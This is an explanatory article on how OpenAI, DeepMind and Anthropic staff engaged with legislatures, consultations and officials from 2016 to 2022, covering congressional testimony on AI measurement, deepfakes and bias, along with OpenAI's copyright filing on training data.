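# How OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic Dealt with Governments Before 2023

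## Who spoke to governments for the AI labs before 2023, and how?

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are artificial intelligence (AI) companies. All three started as research organisations, and people still call them "labs". Between 2016 and 2022, a small group of their staff testified to legislatures, answered official consultations, sat on advisory bodies and met officials in Washington, London and Brussels, while governments considered whether AI needed its own laws. The period ends with OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after which official interest in the labs grew very quickly.

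Officials had reason to listen to the labs because few other people could tell them what the largest AI models could do. Clark (2022), one of Anthropic's founders, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that by 2022 training one of these models cost millions to tens of millions of dollars, and that only a small set of mostly private developers did so. The labs employed policy teams to answer officials' questions. Staff on these teams studied the social effects of AI, dealt with governments, or did both.

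### The three labs

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, a 2018 statement to the US House of Representatives, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

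The money turned out to be too little, and in March 2019 OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars, much of it in computing. It moved most of its staff into a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the original non-profit. For the first round of investors the multiple was 100. The non-profit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The new company had around 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy.

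A year later it had something to sell. In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) released its first commercial product, an interface through which other companies' software could send text to models of the GPT-3 family and get text back. One of the reasons it gave was that the income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. From then on, in other words, sales of a product that governments might one day regulate helped to fund the people who talked to those governments. That September OpenAI (2020) also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. (The structure has changed again since. As OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, and the business became a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh its mission alongside its profits.)

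Brockman could tell Congress in 2018 that he spoke for a non-profit. When OpenAI's policy director testified there in June 2019, the organisation had had outside investors for at least three months but still had no product.

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, anyone who spoke for the London company to a British minister was also an employee of one of the largest companies in the world. Google confirmed the purchase on 27 January 2014, and press reports put the price at between $400 million and $500 million, according to the news agency AFP in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). DeepMind's best-known founder was Demis Hassabis, whom CBS News' *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* described as a former chess prodigy and game designer. Google reorganised itself in 2015 under a parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind became one of Alphabet's subsidiaries.

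Anthropic was the last of the three labs to be founded. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, started it with his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that it had registered in California on 3 February 2021 and was a for-profit public benefit corporation under Delaware law. A Delaware company can use that label as long as it believes it is acting for the public benefit. It must tell its stockholders so every two years, but nobody audits the claim. In May, Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment, $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. When it raised money a second time, Anthropic said it had around 40 staff.

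### The people

Jack Clark turns up more often than anyone else. He had been a technology journalist for about eight years before he went into AI, and his first title at OpenAI, Strategy and Communications Director, reflected that background. He signed *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), for a House subcommittee, with that title. By the following summer, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), for the House intelligence committee, he was Policy Director. He then left for Anthropic, where he led the policy team, and he appeared before the Senate in September 2022 as one of the company's co-founders. Alongside these jobs he helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that gathers statistics on the progress of AI, first on its steering committee and later as co-chair. He cited the Index in his testimony, and his role there gave him a second, academic affiliation.

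Greg Brockman was a founder of OpenAI and its chief technology officer, not a member of its policy staff. He had previously been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Clark appeared at four of the six congressional hearings in the timeline below, and Brockman at the other two.

Miles Brundage worked mostly out of public view. He joined OpenAI in 2018 with a doctorate in the social study of science and technology, having held a research post at Oxford and worked briefly at the US Department of Energy. His 2024 farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, says he was first a research scientist on the policy team, then Head of Policy Research, and finally Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, a role he held only after 2022.

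Anna Makanju, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as head of public policy, had a background in government. Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju* lists posts at the Pentagon, at the National Security Council, where she was director for Russia, and in the office of Joe Biden when he was vice-president. After 2017 she moved to SpaceX and then to Facebook, where she worked on policy about election interference and online content. She did not yet hold her better-known OpenAI title, vice-president of global affairs, in these years.

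The central figure at DeepMind was Verity Harding. She had been a special adviser to Nick Clegg when he was Britain's deputy prime minister, and then Google's head of security policy in Europe. Sources differ on her title. The University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding* calls her DeepMind's first Global Head of Public Policy, a post that Washington Speakers Bureau's *Verity Harding* dates from 2016, while Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding* describes her as head of a "Policy and Partnerships" team, a "research and engagement" unit that she had founded. She also co-founded the ethics research unit that DeepMind set up in 2017. Hassabis, like Brockman, dealt with government as a founder rather than as a member of a policy team. In June 2018 the British government made him an adviser to its new Office for Artificial Intelligence.

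### Five ways of reaching a government

The people who spoke for the labs used five channels: testimony, consultation responses, advisory seats, private meetings and registered lobbying. The channels differ in who initiates contact and in how much of a written record they leave. What we can now know about the period depends largely on those records.

A legislative committee chooses a subject and invites witnesses to testify, as the House intelligence committee invited Clark. In the United States, witnesses submit a written statement and then answer questions in person, and Congress later prints the whole proceeding. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the official print of one of Clark's hearings, runs to at least 140 pages and includes answers that witnesses, including Clark, sent in afterwards. The House's print of Brockman's 2018 hearing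 has the same structure. He appeared with a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University and the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

British committees do much the same, but call it written and oral evidence. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), from a session on robotics and AI on 24 May 2016, gives the MPs present, the witnesses and their posts, and 82 numbered questions, with a link to the video. This channel has the fullest record of all, but transcripts cover only the meeting itself. They don't show how a committee came to pick OpenAI over another lab, or what committee staff and the witness had already discussed by telephone.

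Anyone can respond to a government consultation. The government body publishes a set of questions and a deadline, and a lab decides whether to reply. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) is typical. It asked for answers of no more than six sides of A4 by 6 September 2017, and encouraged readers to pass the invitation on to anyone else with views. The committee's report, *AI in the UK*, published the next April, cited submissions individually in its footnotes by author and reference number, so readers can trace a sentence in the report to the organisation that suggested it. The American counterpart is the request for information (RFI), an agency's public call for comments before it makes rules, standards or plans. Agencies usually put the replies online, where readers can see the exact wording of a lab's request and of any opposing ones.

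Governments, or organisations they have set up, decide who gets advisory seats. In 2018 and 2019 Harding sat on the expert network of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that drew up the first AI principles agreed between governments. By September 2022 Clark was a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. Some arrangements were less formal. Brockman told Congress that OpenAI had taken part in a GAO study of AI in 2017. The surviving records of this advisory work are a list of members, a joint report and sometimes minutes. They prove access but rarely show which member wanted which sentence, because the report contains only the text the members agreed on.

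Either side can initiate private meetings. Clark described how this worked at Anthropic in a comment that a colleague posted for him on an online forum in 2023, after a reader asked what the company's policy team did. He said the team initiated some of the work, such as briefing officials on how AI systems change as they grow. A growing share came from policymakers who contacted the team, which tried to satisfy every request, however junior the official or small the country. The team did this work because it thought it had good information to offer, and because it expected policymakers to later give more weight to advice from labs that "showed up" before it was strategic to do so. Clark also acknowledged that Anthropic had published many RFI responses and talks but never an overview of its work with governments.

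Private meetings may have outnumbered all other contacts combined, but they are the least known. Legislatures keep records of hearings and agencies keep records of consultations, but nobody outside a private meeting has to record it, and the people inside often have reason to be discreet. British departments do publish lists of the outside organisations that ministers meet, with a few words on the subject, and the European Commission does something similar for its most senior people. Members of the US Congress have no comparable duty. When officials below the top ranks hold a meeting, an outsider generally has to know it took place before asking for the papers. The public learned of OpenAI's 2022 approach to Brussels over the EU's planned AI Act only in 2023, when journalists obtained documents from the Commission under freedom-of-information rules.

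Legislators' visits are only partly documented. The Lords committee went to DeepMind on 13 September 2017, a week after its deadline for written evidence. The web page *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* lists the date of the visit but does not describe the conversation.

In registered lobbying, a company pays its own staff or an outside firm to influence officials and records this in a public register. Entries typically list names, broad subjects and, in Washington and Brussels, sums of money, but not the arguments made. Coverage also varies a good deal between capitals. The British register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a lab that sent its own employees to see a minister would not appear in it. A lab's absence from a register is therefore weak evidence that it had no contact with officials.

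### Timeline, 2016 to 2022

The list leans towards hearings and announcements because they have firm dates. It also includes changes within the labs that affected whom a witness was speaking for. The date given for the ethics unit is that of AFP's report, *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017). Clark filed *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) with the House science committee for his second hearing in June 2019.

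| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Harding becomes DeepMind's head of public policy |
| 24 May 2016 | A House of Commons committee questions witnesses on robotics and AI |
| 30 November 2016 | Brockman testifies to a US Senate subcommittee |
| 29 June 2017 | The House of Lords appoints its committee on AI |
| 13 September 2017 | The Lords committee visits DeepMind |
| 4 October 2017 | AFP reports that DeepMind has formed an ethics unit |
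| 2018–2019 | Harding sits on the OECD's network of AI experts |
| 16 April 2018 | The Lords committee publishes its report |
| 18 April 2018 | Clark testifies to a House oversight subcommittee for OpenAI |
| June 2018 | The British government names Hassabis an adviser on AI |
| 26 June 2018 | Brockman testifies to two House science subcommittees |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company |
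| 13 June 2019 | Clark testifies to the House intelligence committee |
| 26 June 2019 | Clark testifies to the House science committee |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI starts selling access to GPT-3 models |
| 3 February 2021 | Anthropic registers in California |
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 2021 | Makanju joins OpenAI as head of public policy |
| April 2022 | The US government names Clark to the National AI Advisory Committee |
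| September 2022 | OpenAI sends EU officials a paper on the draft AI Act |
| 29 September 2022 | Clark testifies to the Senate commerce committee for Anthropic |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

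## What did OpenAI tell Congress from 2016 to 2019?

OpenAI mostly asked Congress to pay for AI research and to learn more about AI. Its witnesses appeared at five hearings between November 2016 and June 2019. None of these witnesses asked for a law that would bind the companies developing AI systems, although one suspected that Congress would want large-scale regulation later. Their most persistent request was for some part of government to measure what AI systems could do and track how quickly they were improving. The agency they named most often for this job was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards.

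The table sorts their main requests. They asked for almost no binding rules. The closest they came was a request for openness in federal procurement, which Clark made in writing at the last of the five hearings and which would affect companies only as suppliers to the government.

| Hearing | Money | Information, tests and talks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2016 | Basic research; better pay on federal research grants | Contests; government monitoring of AI; meetings with industry |
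| 18 April 2018 | PhD places; university start-ups; retraining for workers | An agency to measure AI; more talks between officials and researchers |
| 26 June 2018 | More resources for measuring AI | Contacts between governments, starting with shared measurements |
| 13 June 2019 | Research on detecting fake media; public education | Benchmarks for fake media; tools that platforms share |
| 26 June 2019 | Research that mixes disciplines | Tests for bias; labels on datasets |

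### November 2016: open research and an American lead

Brockman was the first to testify, to the Senate commerce committee's subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, thought this was the first congressional hearing on AI, according to *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* from the Computing Research Association, which represents computer scientists. The other witnesses were Eric Horvitz, head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond; Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University; and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

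Brockman argued in *Statement of Greg Brockman* that companies should compete on products and cooperate on basic research. The big industrial laboratories already published their discoveries, he wrote, partly because this attracted the best scientists. They lost little by publishing, since the inventor of a technique is usually the first to use it. DeepMind, for example, had published how its software learned to play Atari video games, but not the details of how Google then used such methods to make its data centres more efficient. Brockman thought this openness had drawn AI researchers to the United States, which led the field but had no monopoly. Chinese teams had won the top categories of a Stanford-led image-recognition contest that year.

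Brockman wanted more federal money to protect the lead. The government had put about $1.1 billion into unclassified AI work in 2015. He compared this with evidence, highlighted by the White House economist Jason Furman, that the best level of spending on basic research would be two to four times the actual level. The comparison was loose, because the estimate covered basic research in general and didn't show how much the government should spend on AI. Brockman also suggested that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, allow higher salaries on its grants, because industry's demand for people with AI training was "insatiable".

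Brockman based his case for measurement on public contests. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a 150-mile race for self-driving cars in the Mojave Desert, and the best car covered seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished an urban course. A Stanford-led contest in recognising images began in 2010, and in 2012 a team won it with a neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples. That result set off the AI boom, and one of the winners, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. Brockman had picked contests that worked, so his examples don't show how often contests succeed. He said he wanted more of them because officials needed to tell progress from hype, given that advanced AI had seemed "just around the corner for decades", and he did not use the term AGI.

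Brockman also asked for regular talks about safety, security and ethics. The internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought, and he hoped AI developers would do better. Officials could tell companies what the government needed to know, and companies could then monitor it. OpenAI was largely supporting the existing plans of the Obama administration, which had seven weeks left in office. The White House had already recommended such meetings in a 2016 report, and Brockman endorsed several of its other proposals.

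Cruz brought up Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, was right that AI developers might be "summoning the demon". CRA reported that none of the witnesses saw an imminent threat, but all thought it was time to start considering the problem.

### April 2018: norms before laws

Clark's first hearing was the third in a series on AI held by a House oversight subcommittee chaired by Will Hurd. Clark wanted researchers, companies and officials to agree on ethical norms for what developers should and should not build or release. Once agreed, he wrote, these norms could become "templates for law" and make it much easier for Congress to regulate the consequences of AI. But he also hoped they would make "hard laws" unnecessary in some areas and keep Congress from having to regulate in reaction to events.

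Clark started with norms because he thought older methods of control did not suit AI. AI software runs on ordinary computers, anyone can copy it, and people develop it all over the world. The techniques that find tumours in X-rays can also help put people under surveillance. Clark illustrated this problem by drawing on a report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had helped write. He reasoned that if governments could not easily control who had the software, developers had to think like attackers before releasing it.

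Clark said that norms worked, and cited research on bias as proof. When researchers showed that an AI system treated groups of people unequally, he said, the company running it had usually made substantive changes. He also praised AI Now, a research institute at New York University, for working with communities that automated decisions were likely to affect and drawing up recommendations for public agencies. These examples were evidence that outside criticism could shame companies into fixing their systems, but weaker evidence that developers would restrain themselves before anyone complained, which was the purpose of his norms. AI Now was also an awkward example for him to cite, as its co-founder showed the following year.

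Clark had firmer numbers on the workforce. In 2011 the University of California at Berkeley received 474 applications for doctorates in AI and could admit 13 students. By 2018 it received 2,229 and admitted 46. Berkeley had more than tripled its places but was turning away a larger share of applicants. Companies were also hiring academics away from universities and recruiting students earlier. Clark asked for more funded PhD places, including for foreign students, along with seed money for university start-ups and retraining for workers. He cited two conflicting forecasts about jobs. The World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy about 7 million jobs worldwide by 2020 and create 2 million, while the research firm Gartner expected it to create more than it destroyed. Clark concluded only that AI would disrupt labour markets considerably and that someone should measure the effect.

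Through the AI Index, Clark had found that basic facts about AI were missing. Nobody outside the companies knew how fast self-driving cars were improving, because the companies kept their performance figures secret. There was also little information about where governments and businesses were using AI. His most specific proposal was that Congress make one agency, perhaps NIST, the leading measurer of AI, and consider reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced more than 700 reports for the government between 1972 and 1995. He did not propose requiring the car companies to hand over their figures.

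The old office already had supporters in Congress. At Brockman's hearing two months later, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that members were getting closer every year to restoring its funding.

Clark told the subcommittee not to rely too much on people like himself. He wrote that, however well-meaning he and his fellow panellists were, the government would get the most accurate view of AI by learning about it on its own. He also attached the OpenAI Charter, a new statement of the organisation's principles, and suggested that such public commitments become a norm for other companies. In the Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its research in future for safety and security reasons. Seventeen months earlier, Brockman had described open publication to the Senate as the source of America's strength.

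### June 2018: AGI and the danger of a race

When Brockman returned to Congress, he was the only witness who thought AGI might be close. The research and energy subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held the hearing jointly. Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, opened it by saying that AGI was decades away. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the GAO, agreed and added "if at all". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and Google Cloud's chief scientist for AI, spoke for AI4ALL, a non-profit that brings under-represented teenagers into AI research. She talked mainly about diversity and about helping workers instead of replacing them. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon, who was also due to testify, took part only in writing because of a medical emergency.

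Brockman explained that AI systems depend on algorithms, data and computing power. He said developers were running short of data and computing power less often than before, because newer systems could learn from ordinary unlabelled text or generate their own practice data in simulation, and computing power was growing very fast. He did not know whether this would be enough to produce AGI and thought it "unwise to be too confident in either direction".

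Brockman thought the main danger of AGI was rapid change, which might leave people in a world they did not want before they had noticed where they were heading. He argued that a military arms race would make this worse, because countries that feared losing would feel pressure to deploy an AGI before checking that it was safe. He gave no historical case or data for this, only a plausible argument from incentives. He therefore recommended that governments invest in measuring AI and lay the foundations for international coordination. He thought measurement was also the practical way to start coordinating, because specialists in each government would want to compare methods with their counterparts abroad.

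Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, noticed that Brockman and the GAO disagreed about AGI and asked Brockman what the GAO had missed. Brockman said he did not know the GAO's report well enough to comment, although his own written testimony mentioned OpenAI's part in the study. He restated the argument from computing power. Persons replied that many specialists were "mildly skeptical". He said that real problems were far more complex than they looked, and that nobody had properly defined the intelligence that these machines would have to match.

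The members were more interested in competition than in coordination. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked for a yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in a bad position, and all three witnesses said yes. That exchange left little room for Brockman's written warning about an adversarial climate. But when Debbie Lesko of Arizona asked which countries led the field, he added that they should coordinate on safety and ethics.

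Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether the government needed a new agency for AI. Brockman said it did not and that existing bodies could do the work. He suggested contests and standard test environments for robots, and he welcomed talk of giving NIST a role. The science committee planned to take up a bill the next day that would require NIST to support the development of AI.

When Paul Tonko of New York asked how to help universities excel in AI, Brockman frankly said that they could hardly keep up, a problem that suited OpenAI's competitive position. Industry paid far more, he said, and research now required enormous computing power. OpenAI's latest game-playing system had needed about 10,000 machines. He thought academics had to get access to such resources but didn't propose how.

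### What the 300,000-fold figure measured

Brockman based his view of AGI on a single calculation, OpenAI's estimate of the computing power, or compute, used in the largest AI training runs. In a training run, a developer feeds data to a neural network and adjusts it until it performs well. Brockman reported that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, growing 300,000-fold in total. He said that under Moore's Law, the old rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months, the growth over the same period would have been 12-fold.

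The two totals are consistent with each other but imply a period slightly shorter than "six years". A 300,000-fold increase takes about 18.2 doublings, which at 3.5 months each comes to five years and four months. In that time, Moore's Law would give about 3.5 doublings, or close to a 12-fold increase. Over six full years, the same rates would give increases of about 1.5 million-fold and 16-fold. So Brockman rounded the period up, which does not weaken his argument much.

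The comparison with Moore's Law is a bigger problem, because Moore's Law describes how quickly hardware improves, while OpenAI's figure measured how much hardware a developer chose to use and for how long. A lab that goes from training on one machine to training on 1,000 raises its compute a thousandfold without any progress in chips. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase was 25,000 times the 12-fold increase expected from Moore's Law. The difference must have come from things like more machines, longer runs and more specialised chips, and much of that costs money. Brockman acknowledged some of this in his written statement, crediting faster computers and better methods of training on many computers at once. In his spoken statement he left out the explanation and asked members to imagine a phone battery that used to last a day and now lasted 800 years.

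The figure also did not measure how much better AI had become. Compute is an input, and results do not have to grow in proportion to it. If a system's score on some test rose by five points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 300,000-fold increase would raise the score by about 27 points. The figure covered only the very largest runs, so it described what the richest laboratories could afford, not what a typical researcher had.

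About half of Brockman's case was a forecast. He told Lipinski, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript, that he was talking about roughly ten orders of magnitude of growth, or a factor of ten billion. The 300,000-fold rise accounts for about five and a half of those orders. The rest depended on compute doubling every 3.5 months for another five years, which would multiply it by about 145,000. As support, he mentioned that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups building AI computers. But if the amount of computing a dollar buys grew only at the pace of Moore's Law, about tenfold in five years, a single run would cost about 14,000 times as much, turning a $1 million run into a $14 billion one. The forecast therefore required much faster improvement in chips than usual, unprecedented budgets, or some of both.

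The figure was decent evidence for Brockman's narrower point. It gave members a reason not to dismiss AGI without looking into it, though it could not show when AGI would arrive. It was also a good example of the kind of measurement he wanted the government to do.

Members of Congress remembered the figure. Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut said the 300,000-fold growth in computing made Moore's Law "look puny". Foster, who had used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, recognised the algorithms but found the difference in computing power "breathtaking". A year later Clark gave the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the same number, "more than 300,000 times in the last 6 years". If the doubling had continued, the total would by then have been about ten times higher. He added that the growth had come with heavy investment, mainly by industry. At that hearing Don Beyer, a Virginia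 Democrat, cited 300,000 against 12 as an increase in "machine-learning power", although OpenAI had counted calculations. He then asked what he called the Skynet question, about what to do when AI was running everyone's lives, and whether machines might become conscious.

### 13 June 2019: deepfakes and who should be liable

The House intelligence committee invited Clark to discuss deepfakes, recordings in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. A crudely doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had recently drawn millions of views on Facebook in 48 hours, and the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, feared worse in the 2020 election. The transcript, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), lists three other witnesses. David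 Doermann had run DARPA's programme for detecting manipulated media, Danielle Citron taught law at the University of Maryland, and Clint Watts studied influence operations at the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

Clark warned in writing that the problem would get worse and that few technical remedies would work on their own. Scientists use the same basic methods that can fake a voice or a face to analyse health data or design medical devices, so Congress could not suppress the fakes at their source without harming research. While preparing his testimony, Clark found so many free deepfake programs online that he did not examine the paid ones. He also had experience with the risk of misuse, since OpenAI was releasing its text generator GPT-2 in stages for fear that people would use it to write fake news. Finally, he had asked the AI community for suggestions, and a common theme in the replies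 was that regulating basic AI research would not be productive. This evidence was weaker, since only 25 people replied and some of them worked in the field that such rules would cover.

He proposed three kinds of remedies. The technical ones were mostly research. He wanted steady federal funding for work on detection, particularly on whether detectors could keep an edge over generators in the long run, since progress in one often improves the other. The remedies he called institutional were for social media platforms, which could confirm that a video came straight from somebody's phone, label material of unknown origin, and share detection tools with one another. Makers of editing software could also keep a log of changes to an image. His proposals for the government were shared benchmarks for fake media, public education about AI, and more money for programmes like Doermann's. He suspected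 that "large-scale regulation" would come up as the technology evolved, but for the moment he wanted Congress to concentrate on giving people better information.

The case for measurement was stronger at this hearing than at any earlier one. Clark pointed out in his spoken statement that researchers had been developing these techniques in public for years. The government could have tracked their progress by reading the papers, but it had not, so Congress did not hold a hearing about them until a year and a half before an election.

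But Clark's own record on deepfakes shows how much technical monitoring can miss, since benchmarks of image quality don't measure harm to people. In April 2018 he had told Hurd's subcommittee there was no indication that deepfakes had directly harmed anyone. Citron told the intelligence committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who wrote about government corruption and the persecution of religious minorities. After Ayyub published an article that April, people circulated a fake sex video with her face in it, along with her home address. She received rape threats, could not work and stayed off online platforms for months.

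Unlike Clark, Citron also asked for a change in the law. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, online platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. She proposed that platforms keep this immunity only if they moderate content reasonably, and she was drafting a model statute against harmful impersonation. Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, objected that whoever built the filters would put their own bias into them. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, worried about satire.

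Peter Welch of Vermont asked the whole panel about liability. Clark doubted that imposing rules on platforms would work, because people would quickly build new platforms to evade them, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence transcript. He thought one could hold users responsible for certain kinds of posts, which was the closest any OpenAI witness came in these years to endorsing legal liability. Welch then asked who would be liable if a fake video ruined a company's stock market launch, and Clark deferred to "the lawyer". Citron answered that the video's creator would be liable, and that current law placed no liability on the platform. To keep party politics out of decisions about what was fake, Clark suggested open technical standards that academics would develop and other scientists could check.

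### 26 June 2019: Clark beside Whittaker

Two weeks later, Clark appeared again, before the full House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He said AI systems had become "good enough" for companies and governments to use widely, and that members should ask for whom they were good enough, and at what. Image-recognition programs that identified products from rich countries failed on products from poor ones. Speech recognition did badly with strong accents, and commercial face-recognition systems did badly with darker skin. In a stranger failure, software began to misidentify objects in a picture of a room after researchers added an elephant. Clark blamed much of this on the people who chose the data and the goals, because they came from similar backgrounds and built their own values into the systems.

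Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, spoke just before Clark and described many of the same failures. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who spoke after him, described more. She had measured a 31 percent error rate for women of colour in an Amazon product that made no errors on white men. The fourth witness, Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, talked mainly about health data. Clark and Whittaker largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about what Congress should do.

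Clark made three suggestions. He wanted the government to bring academics and companies together to create better tests, along with labels that tell people what a dataset contains. He wanted an agency such as NIST to test AI systems regularly and report "who they're failing". He also wanted more funding for research that includes lawyers, social scientists and philosophers. Whittaker made four suggestions, all of which would have required legislation. She wanted companies and public bodies to assess an AI system's effects before acquiring or using it, and technology companies to waive trade secrecy where it obstructed oversight. She also wanted the public to know when AI played a part in decisions about consumers, and stronger protection for whistleblowers and for employees who refused work on grounds of conscience.

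Clark and Whittaker differed most clearly over the algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of whom a system might harm. Clark listed it among the things that government, industry and academia could develop together, while Whittaker wanted Congress to make it compulsory. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, then asked how to get developers to build in safety when customers might not notice the benefit. Clark said that technologists love to compete, and proposed a contest for the least biased system. Whittaker said that companies should be liable for the harm their systems caused, and that the most powerful people inside them should bear the most responsibility.

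Clark had some reason to put testing first, since a law against biased systems is hard to apply until somebody can reliably detect bias. He told McNerney that tests could grow into "loose standards" which others would adopt. Whittaker's assessments would have needed such methods too. But testing also requires access to the systems, and Whittaker told the committee that corporate secrecy made independent audits nearly impossible. Clark did not explain in his spoken evidence how NIST would get access to systems that their owners preferred to keep closed. When McNerney objected that opening up trade secrets would hurt American companies competing with China, Whittaker said she meant access only for independent auditors and researchers.

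No test could answer her deeper objection, which was that a face-recognition system that never makes a mistake can still do harm if an employer or a police force uses it to control people who cannot refuse. Clark seemed to agree. He said that the technical faults would be easier to deal with than the social questions of who used these systems and on whom, and that the committee should focus on the social questions. Yet nothing he proposed in his opening statement would have limited who could use a system or for what.

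Commercial interest alone does not explain this. OpenAI had nothing on sale in June 2019, and Whittaker's rules would have applied mainly to companies that supplied software for hiring, policing or managing workers. Buolamwini's proposed 0.5 percent tax on the revenue of six large technology companies, to pay for independent research, would not have affected OpenAI either. OpenAI was focused on systems that did not exist yet, while Whittaker was concerned about people already at risk, such as warehouse workers whom an algorithm might dismiss. When Beyer asked his Skynet question, Clark replied that the responsible course was to build institutions that could cope with "really powerful AI systems", and that this was why he wanted large-scale measurement of the systems already in use. He saw the tests partly as practice for later.

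McNerney asked Clark whether his three recommendations would be enough to bring a broader set of values into AI. Clark called them "necessary but not sufficient". He said he suspected other measures existed but had none to suggest.

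## What did OpenAI and Anthropic ask of US agencies and the Senate from 2019 to 2022?

OpenAI's filings to federal agencies dealt more with its own business than its witnesses' testimony to Congress had. It asked the government to accept that it could train models on copyrighted work without permission, and to base export rules on who was using a technology and why, rather than on how powerful the technology was. After Clark moved to Anthropic, the company took up the case for measurement and made it more specific. It proposed that academics study large models on publicly funded computers and that NIST turn the best of the resulting tests into standards.

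### Copyright and training data

On 30 October 2019 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) asked for comments on intellectual property and AI. One of its questions was whether copyright law dealt adequately with AI systems that learn from large amounts of copyrighted material. OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence* answered only that question. Clark signed it with OpenAI's general counsel, a policy researcher and a member of its technical staff.

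OpenAI had a practical reason to care about copyright, because it had trained its text generator GPT-2 on more than 8 million documents from the internet, and US copyright protects almost everything people post there from the moment they write it. OpenAI's defence was fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors, and OpenAI thought the first and fourth mattered most.

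The first factor is the purpose of the copying. Judges favour a use that is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose. OpenAI argued that authors had written their web pages for people to read, while it copied them so that a program could learn the patterns in human writing. The second factor, the nature of the copied work, rarely decides a case. The third is how much the user copies. OpenAI acknowledged that training data sometimes included nearly all of a work, but said the relevant amount was how much of it the public could then read. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI reasoned that authors would lose no audience, because only machines processed the training data.

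OpenAI's best precedent was *Authors Guild v. Google*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2015. Google had scanned tens of millions of books without permission to let people search them and see short snippets, and the court ruled that this was fair use. Another appeals court had allowed search engines to display thumbnails of copyrighted pictures. OpenAI said that training was more transformative than either use because a trained model generates new works instead of showing people parts of existing ones.

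That difference can also count against OpenAI. A search engine may send a reader to a book, whereas a text generator may write something the reader uses instead of the book. OpenAI's own footnotes quoted the rule that judges must consider what would happen to the market if such copying became widespread. OpenAI responded by treating training and output as separate questions. It argued that authors could sue over output that reproduced their work, but that if AI systems merely made it harder for authors to earn a living, the remedy should be taxation and redistribution. This was a coherent reading of copyright, which doesn't protect writers from competitors with a similar style. But authors would have had to depend on redistribution that nobody had enacted, and OpenAI ignored the possibility that they would want to sell licences for training.

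OpenAI also said that well-constructed systems generally do not reproduce any significant part of their training data. In December 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, extracted about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2. That was a tiny number compared with the 8 million documents in the model's training data, but it was enough to make OpenAI's claim look too confident.

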